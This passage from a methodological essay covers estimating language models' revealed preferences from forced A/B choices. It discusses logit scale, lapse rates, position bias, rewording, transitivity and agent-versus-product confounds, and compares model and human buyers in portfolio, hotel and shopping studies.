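At temperature 0, only the order of the logits matters, so multiplying them all by ten would not change any of the letters. The letters therefore contain no information about how large the logits are, and the overall size of the fitted weights has to be determined by something else.

Suppose the logit gap is exactly a weighted sum. Then some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, and each doubling of those weights raises the predicted probability of every recorded answer. Without a prior, the best-fitting weights are therefore infinite, which statisticians call separation. A standard-normal prior makes them finite, but their size depends on the prior and the number of choices. For an agent that always decides by noise level alone, the most probable weight on noise would be around −1.7 after 16 random pairs and −4.4 after 100, even though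 the agent's preference is the same.

In practice, the gap also includes effects that the weighted sum doesn't capture, such as a position bias or an interaction between two attributes. In a regression on letters at temperature 0, these effects act as noise, so the fitted weights are large if the attributes dominate the noise and small otherwise. Small weights for Valjean could mean that the model barely distinguishes the cereals, or that it has strong preferences which five separate weights describe poorly. The scale can differ between agents within one model, which matters when researchers pool many agents' weights in a single correlation.

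Reading the logits makes the scale of the weights measurable, but not comparable across models. Buchanan and Foster found that an extra percentage point of expected return moved the logit gap by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B, a nearly fortyfold difference. Risk aversion, which is a ratio of weights, varied by less than a factor of four across all twelve models. Raw weights can also rank models incorrectly by risk aversion. The raw weight on risk is about six times as large in Gemma 4 31B as in Ministral 3 8B, but Ministral is more risk-averse. Gemma has larger logit gaps of every kind, and its weight on risk relative to its weight on return is less than half of Ministral's.

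The scale also changes with the settings. When the researcher samples answers, doubling the temperature halves every fitted weight but doesn't change their ratios. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, the researcher can't separate its effect from that of the logits, however many answers they collect. Asking the four small models to reason before answering raised the scale in all of them, by 4% in Gemma 2 9B and almost fivefold in Llama 3.1 8B.

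For these reasons, researchers usually compare ratios. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar statistical model to medical decisions. The researchers asked language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the weight each model implicitly gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They fixed the scale of the noise at 1 and reported each weight relative to that of a false alarm. They also asked each model, in a separate prompt, how likely the illness was. Without that probability, they couldn't have told whether a model that rarely diagnosed diabetes thought it unlikely or gave a high weight to avoiding false alarms.

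The vacuum prompt states all five figures, which makes such confusion less likely but still possible. A high weight on suction could reflect a belief either that Bourne wants very clean floors or that another 100 air watts would make them much cleaner.

Ratios become erratic when the denominator is close to zero. Even with a large denominator, the errors in both weights contribute to the error in the ratio. If the estimated weights are 2 for suction and 1 for filtration, each with a standard error of 0.55 from 100 choices, the ratio of filtration to suction is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the two errors are independent. Price often makes a good denominator, because models tend to give it a substantial weight and the ratio is then an amount of money. If no single attribute is reliable enough, researchers can divide each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all five weights.

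### Allowing for lapses

A logistic regression assumes that errors become rarer as the gap between the options' scores grows. But a model that occasionally answers without regard to the options will sometimes be wrong on easy pairs too. If A scores 5 points higher than B, the logistic formula gives B a probability of 0.7%, so a single answer of B divides the likelihood of the whole record by about 150. The regression can accommodate such an answer only by reducing the weights, which makes the model's preferences appear weaker than they are.

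*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates such errors separately from preferences. For a single choice between two options, its formula becomes

$$P(A)=(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda v}}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the difference in value between the options, and $\lambda$ is the precision, which is how closely the choices follow that difference. The lapse rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the model picks at random. Since larger weights and a higher precision have the same effect on the choices, the researchers fix the scale by making the absolute values of the main weights add up to 1. Bourne's assumed weights would become 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, with a precision of 5. A lapse rate of 10% would raise the probability of A in the vacuum example only from 0.34 to 0.35. But it would raise the probability of B from 0.7%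 to 5.6% in the pair where A leads by a score of 5, so a single choice of B there would no longer distort the weights much.

The researchers tested their approach on three open-weight models that played games about shared resources and contributions to a common good. To learn how much the choices varied, they ran each of 100 scenarios per game ten times, at a temperature of 0.6. They then predicted choices in scenarios left out of the fit. These predictions were worse when the researchers estimated the preferences by assuming that the model almost always chose the best action.

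This supports allowing for imperfect choices, but it doesn't show that lapses matter for a choice between vacuums. The games lasted up to five rounds, and the full model also allowed for short-sighted planning, discounting of future rewards and a habit of repeating the last action. The comparison removed all of these together. How much behavior is attributed to preferences rather than errors also depends on the assumed form of each. A player who contributes little may care little about the other player or may fail to look ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that fitting both explanations at once doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

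Errors in one-letter answers seem to follow a different pattern. Buchanan and Foster counted how often their open-weight models chose the same position in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both attributes. It happened in 14% of comparisons with a trade-off and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good under the model's own estimated preferences. A constant lapse rate describes this poorly, since it would also produce errors on the easy pairs. A bias towards one position fits much better, because it matters only in close choices.

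So for one-letter answers, correcting for position is the first priority. Lapses may matter more when a model reasons at length before choosing and can lose track of which option is which. A set of 100 random pairs at temperature 0 is too small to estimate the lapse rate well, because few of the pairs have an option that is better on all five attributes. Adding 50 pairs that do have one provides a direct check. If the model gets all 50 right, its error rate on such pairs is probably below 6%. A random pick would be right half the time, so the lapse rate is probably below about 12%.

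## Checking that the weights are stable

A regression returns five weights for any list of answers, even random ones. If a model chose a vacuum at random from each of 100 pairs, each weight estimated with a standard-normal prior would typically be about 0.4 above or below zero. Rescaling the largest weight to 100 would hide how small all five were. The weights would still reproduce about 59% of the answers, or about 72% with only 16 pairs, because a regression with five adjustable numbers always fits some of the noise.

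### Predicting choices left out of the fit

The simplest check is to estimate the weights from 80 of the 100 pairs and use them to predict the answers to the other 20. Weights estimated from coin-toss answers will be right only about half the time. If the researcher asked about each pair in both orders, both versions must go in the same group. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* kept them together by setting aside 5% of the pairs regardless of order.

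Predicting choices better than chance is too easy a test. A rule that weights every attribute equally, using common sense to decide whether each one counts for or against a vacuum, will predict many choices between vacuums. The fitted weights are evidence of the model's priorities only if they predict better than this rule.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) shows the size of the difference. The experiment used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. Sixteen configurations of language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A regression fitted to 80% of the pairs then predicted the choices in the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the outcome and one in which it didn't, the regression ranked them correctly about 92% of the time. With the seven versions shuffled,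 it still ranked them correctly 66% of the time, because some alternatives are easier to beat than others.

A poor fit can show up even without new pairs. Yamin and colleagues fitted costs to models' medical decisions, and those costs matched 61% of Llama 4 Scout's choices and 82% of those GPT-5 made with minimal reasoning. The remaining choices don't follow the rule, even though they were used to fit the costs.

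Predicting choices in a different kind of task is even harder. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* reports that a model fitted to one strategic game still had some predictive value in others.

### Agreement between two halves of the data

Another check is to split Bourne's 100 pairs at random into two sets of 50, estimate the weights from each set and compare them. Five weights are too few for a meaningful correlation, so the researcher would pool all 500 weights from the 100 agents. If every agent's weights were about as spread out as those assumed for Bourne, and the model sampled its answers at temperature 1, the two halves would correlate at about 0.6.

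The full set of choices is more reliable than either half. If the halves correlate at $r$, the standard estimate of the full set's reliability is

$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

which is 0.75 here. The square root of the reliability, 0.87, is roughly the highest correlation these weights could have with anything else, including a perfectly accurate report. Plunkett and colleagues published their data, so anyone can compute this ceiling for their native weights.

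Running the same prompts twice can't replace comparing halves, because at temperature 0 the answers should hardly change, whether or not they reflect a preference. The two halves can also agree on a result that depends on the type of pair. Buchanan and Foster measured the position bias of Qwen3 8B on ten random sets of portfolio pairs, and it was always close to one logit towards the second option. On their D-optimal pairs, the same model leaned 0.3 logits towards the first.

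### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran the fullest set of checks, on choices for which the prompt names no agent. They tested twelve models with six diagnostics, each based on a condition that economists impose on a rational chooser:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters on offer.
- Reflexivity concerns two identical portfolios. It is 1 if the model splits its answers evenly and 0 if it always gives the same letter.
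- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity is the share of chains (A over B, B over C) in which the model also prefers A to C.
- Continuity concerns a portfolio that changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better. The model should be indifferent somewhere along the way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others. The score is 1 if adding it leaves the odds between those two unchanged.

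Monotonicity was perfect in all twelve models, and so was continuity wherever the researchers could test it. Completeness was at least 0.96 in every model except the two Llamas. The other results varied much more:

| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant option | Risk aversion $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
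| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |
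| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |

Every model was risk-averse, with coefficients from 0.0031 to 0.0114. To see what that spread means, take a choice between portfolio A, with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B, with 12% and 30%. The average squared return $R$ is 36 + 100 = 136 for A and 144 + 900 = 1,044 for B. A model prefers B if its $\beta$ is below

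$$\frac{12-6}{1044-136}\approx 0.0066$$

GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, takes B and Ministral, at 0.011, takes A, so two clients who gave the same instruction, one to each model, would hold very different portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 also take A, GPT-4o is close to indifferent, and the other seven models take B.

GPT-4o mini's preference is firmer than Ministral's. Multiplying each model's difference in score by its estimated scale gives a logit gap, which implies that at temperature 1, GPT-4o mini would answer B about 76% of the time and Ministral would answer A about 60% of the time. Ministral also favours whichever option comes first, by 0.38 logits on average, so if B were listed first, it would choose each option about half the time.

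### Swapping the options

When given two identical portfolios, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose one letter more than 99% of the time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the client gets the same one either way. But position also determines some of the models' choices when the portfolios differ and there is a real trade-off between them.

The reflexivity score is a poor measure of how often position decides a model's choice. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score and Gemma 4 the worst, yet position decided 14% of Llama's trade-offs and only 4% of Gemma's. Llama's position bias is small in logits, but its preferences are also small, so the bias can still decide the choice. Counting how often the model picks the same letter after the options are swapped is more informative.

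The two GPT-4o versions are the same dated releases that Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned, and the 2025 study reports no control with the options swapped. A bias towards option A could not have created a consistent preference for a feature such as suction power if the stronger vacuum was equally likely to be A or B. The team's regression software also includes an intercept by default, which absorbs a constant bias. But a bias that grows when the options are close would add noise to the native weights and probably lower their correlation with the reported weights. This effect would be largest for agents about which the model has only weak assumptions. It may be smaller than the portfolio results suggest, because both models had already been trained on 5,000 examples in the same A/B format.

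Other tasks show position effects at least as large. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models pick the better of two summaries. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent.

Averages can be stable even when the position of the options decides many of the choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments on whether models favour text written by their own kind. Position decided a median of 40% of the choices, but in the runs that recorded order, removing those choices changed the average preference for a model's own text only from −0.026 to −0.025. Individual comparisons moved by as much as 0.42. A researcher could therefore have reason to trust an average over 100 agents but not yet the weights for one agent, such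 as Bourne.

### Rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster also gave the seven open-weight models the same portfolios in two other wordings. One was a compact list, and the other replaced phrases such as "Choose the portfolio" with near-synonyms such as "Select the portfolio". The table below shows the estimated risk aversion and, in brackets, which portfolio each model would take in the example above. The last column covers four of the models and comes from a separate test in which they explained their reasoning before choosing.

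| Model | Original | Compact | Near-synonyms | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 (A) | 0.0043 (B) | 0.0043 (B) | 0.0065 (B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 (A) | 0.0002 (B) | 0.0058 (B) | 0.0050 (B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 (A) | 0.0065 (B) | 0.0051 (B) | 0.0097 (A) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 (B) | 0.0050 (B) | 0.0032 (B) | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 (B) | 0.0044 (B) | 0.0050 (B) | – |
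| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 (B) | 0.0039 (B) | 0.0021 (B) | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 (B) | 0.0033 (B) | 0.0036 (B) | 0.0039 (B) |

Under the original wording, three of the seven models choose the safer portfolio. Under either alternative, all seven choose the riskier one, though Gemma 2 only barely with the compact list. Llama 3.1 8B goes from the second most risk-averse to the least. The standard error on Ministral's original estimate is 0.0003, and rewording the prompt moved the estimate by more than 20 times that. A standard error of this kind measures how well the formula fits the answers to one prompt and doesn't include the effect of changing the prompt.

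Still, no wording made any model risk-seeking, and changing the wording barely changed how risk-averse Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B were. The claim that models are risk-averse by default is much better supported than the ranking of models by risk aversion.

Yamin and colleagues found a similar effect when they added the model's own earlier estimate of the probability of illness to the prompt. The implied costs changed substantially, and the models became less willing to defer a diagnosis, even though the prompt gave them no new medical information.

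Researchers can't easily predict which rewordings will matter. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that nearly identical instructions could strengthen or weaken particular biases, usually for no obvious reason. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which tested moral dilemmas on the same two GPT-4o releases, argues that no wording gives privileged access to what the model would endorse. For attribute weights, this means using several wordings and reporting how much the estimates vary.

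### Looking for cycles

A weighted sum gives every option a score, so it can't produce a cycle in which vacuum A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Random pairs almost never share an option, so the usual data can't reveal a cycle. To check for one, the researcher has to choose sets of three vacuums and ask about every pair within each set, presenting each pair in both orders.

Cycles were rare in the portfolio experiment. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, and the next lowest was 0.957. Haiku's score may be partly due to chance, because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate its preferences from 25 answers per question. However, GPT-4o had no cycles under the same procedure.

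The test above checks only the direction of each preference, and portfolios described by two numbers are an easy case. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) sets a stricter standard. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Any single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every option would satisfy this. Seven open-weight models violated it on jokes, moral dilemmas and even factual questions about city populations. The violations remained within a single wording and order. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B preferred hitting a male athlete to a male executive, and the executive to an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to the athlete.

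Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each internally consistent, and uses different ones at different times. If a model treats Valjean as thrifty in some choices and generous in others, a regression returns an average that describes neither. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one, but it can't be the whole explanation for the violations, because they also occurred for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, where the method found only one ranking.

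A related test changes a single attribute. If a vacuum becomes quieter and nothing else changes, it should never lose to a rival it used to beat. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with their seven versions of each outcome. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when models compared each version with a fixed alternative, the chance of choosing the outcome rose or held steady through all seven versions in only 60% of cases. This test is strict, since one small dip is enough to fail, but it can also be too lenient, since a model that always rejects the outcome passes. Even so, the results show that perfect scores on obvious comparisons, like those in the portfolio study, don't guarantee consistent trade-offs.

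### Adding an option that nobody should want

Adding a third, worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two in every model. GPT-4o's score of 0.301 corresponds to a shift of about 1.7 logits, enough to turn a 50–50 split into 85–15.

As with identical options, the score is misleading for comparing models because it depends on the raw size of the logits. Gemma 4 scores worst and Llama 3.1 8B best, but dividing each shift by the number of logits the model assigns to one percentage point of return reverses the order. The shift caused by the irrelevant option is then equivalent to roughly 2 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4 for Llama.

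This failure limits the use of weights estimated from pairs, though it doesn't bias them, because a pair never includes a third option. When an online shop shows eight products at once, the weights may correctly predict the model's favourite but misjudge how often the model will buy it.

### Letting the model reason first

The four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with reasoning remained risk-averse, but the degree of their risk aversion changed. Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B would switch from portfolio A to B in the example, though Ministral only barely. Reasoning also increased position bias in all four models, by more than the overall scale of their logits grew, and in Qwen3 8B the bias changed direction.

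These are small models told to explain themselves. Larger models with a built-in reasoning mode do better on some tests. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised the share of outcomes that passed the seven-version test from 41% to 59% in GPT-5.4 and from 25% to 58% in its smallest variant. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by only four points, and GLM-4.5 fell from 80% to 71%. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed its own fitted costs less closely with high reasoning (75%) than with minimal reasoning (82%). When the prompt stated a probability, it followed them more closely with high reasoning, at 99% or more.

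But a model can become more consistent by settling on different preferences. To find out whether reasoning changes the default, the researcher has to estimate the weights on the same pairs with reasoning off and on, and compare them. Of these studies, only the portfolio experiment did this for a preference the prompt left open, and there the preference's direction was preserved better than its strength.

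### Are measured preferences artefacts of the format?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the cultural preferences measured in language models are largely artifacts of how the questions are asked. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Someone who used only one of these formats could have mistaken its effect for a cultural leaning.

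Khan and colleagues also re-examined *Utility Engineering* (2025), which had argued from forced choices that language models have coherent values. They found that some of its main results did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values. They did so at least 48% of the time, and some always did. Forcing a model to choose A or B may therefore create the preference that the question is meant to measure.

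*Utility Engineering* responds that a model expresses indifference through order effects when it has no other way to do so. For example, GPT-4o answers A in both orders when it has no strong view. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split, which correctly describes an indifferent chooser.

The portfolio data support this reply, since position decided near ties most often and never decided a choice in which one portfolio was clearly better. The lean toward one position is also stronger when the portfolios are identical. For Qwen3 14B, it averages 1.4 logits on trade-offs, but the model's score on identical portfolios implies a lean of at least 7 logits. The estimates also track something real in the model, since Buchanan and Foster recovered the levels of risk aversion they had trained into Llama 3.1 8B.

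The reply largely answers the objection about order, provided that the researcher swaps the options, which cancels a lean toward either position. It doesn't answer the objection about wording, because no second prompt cancels the effect of a particular wording. The sceptics are right that a weight from a single prompt, such as the one used for Bourne and Valjean, could be quite different under another prompt.

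The researcher could test the objection about indifference directly by repeating some of the pairs with "no preference" as a third answer. If the model chooses it mainly for pairs whose options are close according to the weights, the forced choices reflected a real ordering. If it chooses it just as often for pairs where the weights strongly favor one option, the weights describe how the model picks a letter when forced to, and they may be a poor guide to what it would do when free to ask the customer.

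## Finding what the default depends on: the agent, the product or the typical buyer

Suppose the weights fitted to a model's choices for Jean Valjean pass every check and show a strong preference for cheap, high-fibre cereal. The model may have assumed this preference for Valjean in particular, who had gone hungry and been to prison, or it may choose the same cereal for anyone. The experiment of Plunkett and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because each of their 100 unseen agents made a different type of decision. Only Valjean chose cereal and only Jason Bourne chose central vacuums, so any difference between their weights could come from the characters or the products.

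The confound doesn't undermine the study's comparison between the weights a model uses and the weights it reports, since that comparison works wherever the weights come from. But it weakens the description of the answers as "native beliefs" about what those agents might prefer. The model could be using what it has learned about the character, or about the product and its usual buyers, or some general idea of how people decide.

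### Crossing every agent with every product

To separate the agent's effect from the product's, the researcher has every agent make choices about every kind of product. With ten agents, ten kinds of product and 100 questions for each combination, that takes 10,000 questions, as many as Plunkett and colleagues asked each model about its unseen agents. Adding a placeholder such as "a person" as an eleventh agent takes another 1,000 questions and shows what the model chooses when the prompt specifies only the product.

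Within a product, every agent should face the same pairs. Then, before fitting any regression, the researcher can count how many of the 100 answers change when Valjean replaces the placeholder. Any edit to the prompt would change some answers, so this count needs a control, such as replacing "a person" with "someone". If the name changes 20 answers and the control changes 18, the name has had almost no effect.

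Comparing one agent across products requires an attribute that the products share, such as price. (Cereals have no hose reach.) For a shared attribute, the weight for agent $a$ and product $p$ splits into four parts:

$$w_{ap}=\mu+\alpha_a+\beta_p+\gamma_{ap}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all combinations of agent and product, $\alpha_a$ is how far the agent departs from it, and $\beta_p$ is how far the product does. The interaction, $\gamma_{ap}$, is the part specific to one combination. It would be large if, for example, the model treated Valjean as thrifty about food but not about appliances.

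The price weights in the following table are invented. Each agent's five weights for a product are scaled so that their absolute values add up to 100, because one-letter answers alone don't determine the scale.

| Invented weights on price | Cereal | Vacuum system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Valjean | −70 | −40 | −55 |
| Jason Bourne | −50 | 0 | −25 |
| Average | −60 | −20 | −40 |

Valjean's average is 15 below the overall average of −40, and Bourne's is 15 above it. The average for cereal is 20 below the overall average, and the average for vacuums is 20 above it. Adding Valjean's −15 and cereal's −20 to the overall average predicts a weight of −75 for Valjean and cereal. The actual weight is −70, so the interaction is 5. In the other three cells it is also 5 or −5. Squaring each part and summing over the four cells gives 1,600 for the product, 900 for the agent and 100 for the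 interaction. The product therefore accounts for about 62% of the variance, the agent for 35% and the interaction for 4%.

The 2025 design would have filled only two of these cells, Valjean's cereal and Bourne's vacuum. The researcher would have seen a gap of 70 and had no way to tell that 40 of it came from the product and 30 from the agent.

Now suppose the placeholder's weights are −50 for cereal and 0 for vacuums, the same as Bourne's. The model then gives Bourne the same attitude to money as any other buyer, and only Valjean a different one. The variance shares can't show this, because they measure each agent against the average of the agents in the study. They also depend on which agents are included, so adding Ebenezer Scrooge would probably raise the agent's share.

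Errors in the estimated weights complicate the split. In a ten-by-ten design with one estimate per cell, about 82% of the variance due to random error looks like interaction, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model assumes something specific about Valjean's preferences in cereal when it doesn't. To correct for this, the researcher can estimate every cell twice, from separate halves of its pairs, then multiply the two interaction terms for each cell and average the products. Independent errors cancel out in that average, leaving the real interaction.

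None of the experiments below crossed characters with products in this way. They provide separate evidence on each source of the default, mostly from purchases for an unnamed user.

### What the product brings with it

A model can describe the tastes that matter for a product without knowing who is buying. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had Qwen3-32B give reasons for choosing either of two films or wines, then condense the reasons into a short list of dimensions. The model also described a typical person at each end of a dimension. For floral aroma in wine, one end was a drinker "who prefers bold or savory wines" and the other was a drinker who enjoys aromatic whites or rosés. These descriptions show that the model has information about how buyers differ, but they don't show which buyer it would assume by default. A researcher could also use such lists to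 find attributes on which two characters might plausibly disagree.

The product suggests a buyer as well. Someone shopping for a central vacuum system probably owns a house, so even "a person" isn't a neutral agent. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which estimated a demand curve for diapers from a model's choices, found high demand overall. The paper suggests that the prompt may be the reason, because it put the model in a store to buy diapers.

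A product's description can change how much weight a model gives to its attributes, even when the facts stay the same. In the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, the prompt explained that access to the hotel club "includes extra services such as breakfast and evening cocktails", the longest description of any feature. When the researchers cut this explanation, the amount Llama 3.3 70B would pay for access fell from 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since a club without a stated breakfast is worth less. But researchers comparing attributes should describe them all at similar length.

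### Comparing the default with real buyers

The 2015 study that supplied the hotel attributes also estimated what real guests would pay, so the models can be compared directly with guests. Reusens and colleagues showed each model 240 pairs of rooms, priced at 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night, and gave it no information about the user. The table gives the implied willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars.

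| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Every number is positive, so the models' preferences match the guests' on which features are desirable, but not on how much each one matters. The view was worth about six times as much as free cancellation for the guests, but only about a sixth as much for GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three models, comes closest to the guests on cancellation and club access, but its value for the view is still a third of theirs.

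The researchers stress that the guests are a reference point, not a correct answer. They were customers of one medium-sized hotel, and a model choosing for an unknown traveller has no reason to match them exactly. Still, a model that shared typical guests' tastes wouldn't reverse their ranking of the view and the cancellation policy. Adjusting the human figures for inflation led to similar findings.

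Market researchers who want to predict real demand need to correct for such differences. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a way to do this for conjoint analysis. A language model and a small group of people answer the same questions, and a statistical model learns to predict the human answers from the language model's answers and the features of the options. The statistical model then adjusts the language model's answers for a much larger group of hypothetical customers. The method assumes that the language model's choices carry some information about people's choices, but not that the two match.

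### Shopping for a user who stated no preference

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people choose between the same products. Seventeen models browsed a mock online store for a user with no stated preferences, looked at two similar products in separate tabs and put one in the cart. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same 50 pairs. In each pair, the ratings differed by at most ten points out of 100, and the more expensive product cost at most 50% more. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen. The last column comes from a second set of pairs with equal ratings, which the people didn't see.

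| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, ratings equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 9 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 34 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 |

The safer conclusion from this large contrast is that the models' choices are much more uniform than a crowd's. Individual people may still have cared about price, because the different tastes of thirty people partly cancel out in an average, while a model applies the same preferences to every pair. The human effects of rating and price were also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A shop whose customers all delegated to GPT-5 would sell its best-rated products far more often than it does now.

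Cherep and colleagues suspect that the models compare ratings first and use price only to break ties. The jump in the last column is weak evidence for this, since price would also decide more choices between equally rated products under a weighted sum. A separate test with wider gaps provides better evidence, because even doubling the price changed the models' choices only modestly. A small advantage therefore seems to count almost as much as a large one, which a weighted sum describes poorly.

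In the eight-product shop of Allouah and colleagues, models were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers in published estimates. A 1% price rise for a product with a small market share would cut its sales by about 1.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and 2.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But for an extra 0.1 in a product's average star rating, GPT-4.1 would accept a price 67% higher, Claude about a third higher and Gemini about a quarter higher. At most one of these trade-offs can be right for a typical customer. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1 and from 10% to 43% with Gemini.

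Some models refuse large payments to spare the user an inconvenience. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 in exchange for an inconvenience to the user, such as a wait or a walk. Mixtral turned down €1,000 for a 10-kilometre walk, an offer many people would gladly accept. Some models also rejected money for no waiting at all, much as people distrust things that are free.

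In a negotiation, the model's default could directly cost the user money. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of experiments with strategic games, finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people. The models played these games for themselves. If they showed the same tendencies when negotiating for a client who had given no instructions, they might offer more than the client would have.

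### A general theory of people

Models may also have a tendency that affects every agent and product alike. In the crossed table, this would be part of $\mu$, the average that all the cells share. Splitting the variance can't detect this tendency because it is the same in every cell, so detecting it requires a comparison with human choices.

The best-known candidate for the default is an assumption that people are rational. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people, and asked models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value (each payoff multiplied by its probability, then added up). For people's actual choices, the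 correlation was only 0.48. Giving the decision-maker a demographic profile changed the results little. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people do.

This result may not apply to the question about Valjean, which allows only a single-letter answer. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the expected-value rule, lower than the human figure, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some cases. The assumption of rationality therefore seems to come from the reasoning, so a model that reasons before choosing may assume a different kind of customer from one that doesn't.

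People also tend to treat each other's choices as more rational than they are. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o infer what someone wanted from what they chose, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human participants. A model trained on human writing may have learned what people believe about buyers, which differs from how buyers behave.

Later work on newer models had similar results. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average. Perfectly logical players would all pick zero, but real people pick higher numbers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. They adjusted their guesses to the described opponents, who ranged from first-year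 undergraduates to experienced game theorists. But they still guessed too low, ARY News' *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds* reports, because they kept assuming that people play more logically than they do.

Models also differ from people in ways that "too rational" doesn't describe. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that models choose more consistently than people between gambles but are less patient and easier to nudge. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published findings about people. Where the human study had found an effect, half the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human size, more often too large than too small.

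### What a description changes

A description of the user can greatly change a model's choices. Reusens and colleagues compared their budget-conscious student with a business traveller whose company paid for everything. When choosing for the student, GPT-4o would pay 160 Hong Kong dollars for club access. For the business traveller, it would pay 12,730, about 80 times as much. Among the real guests, business travellers would pay only 25% more than leisure travellers.

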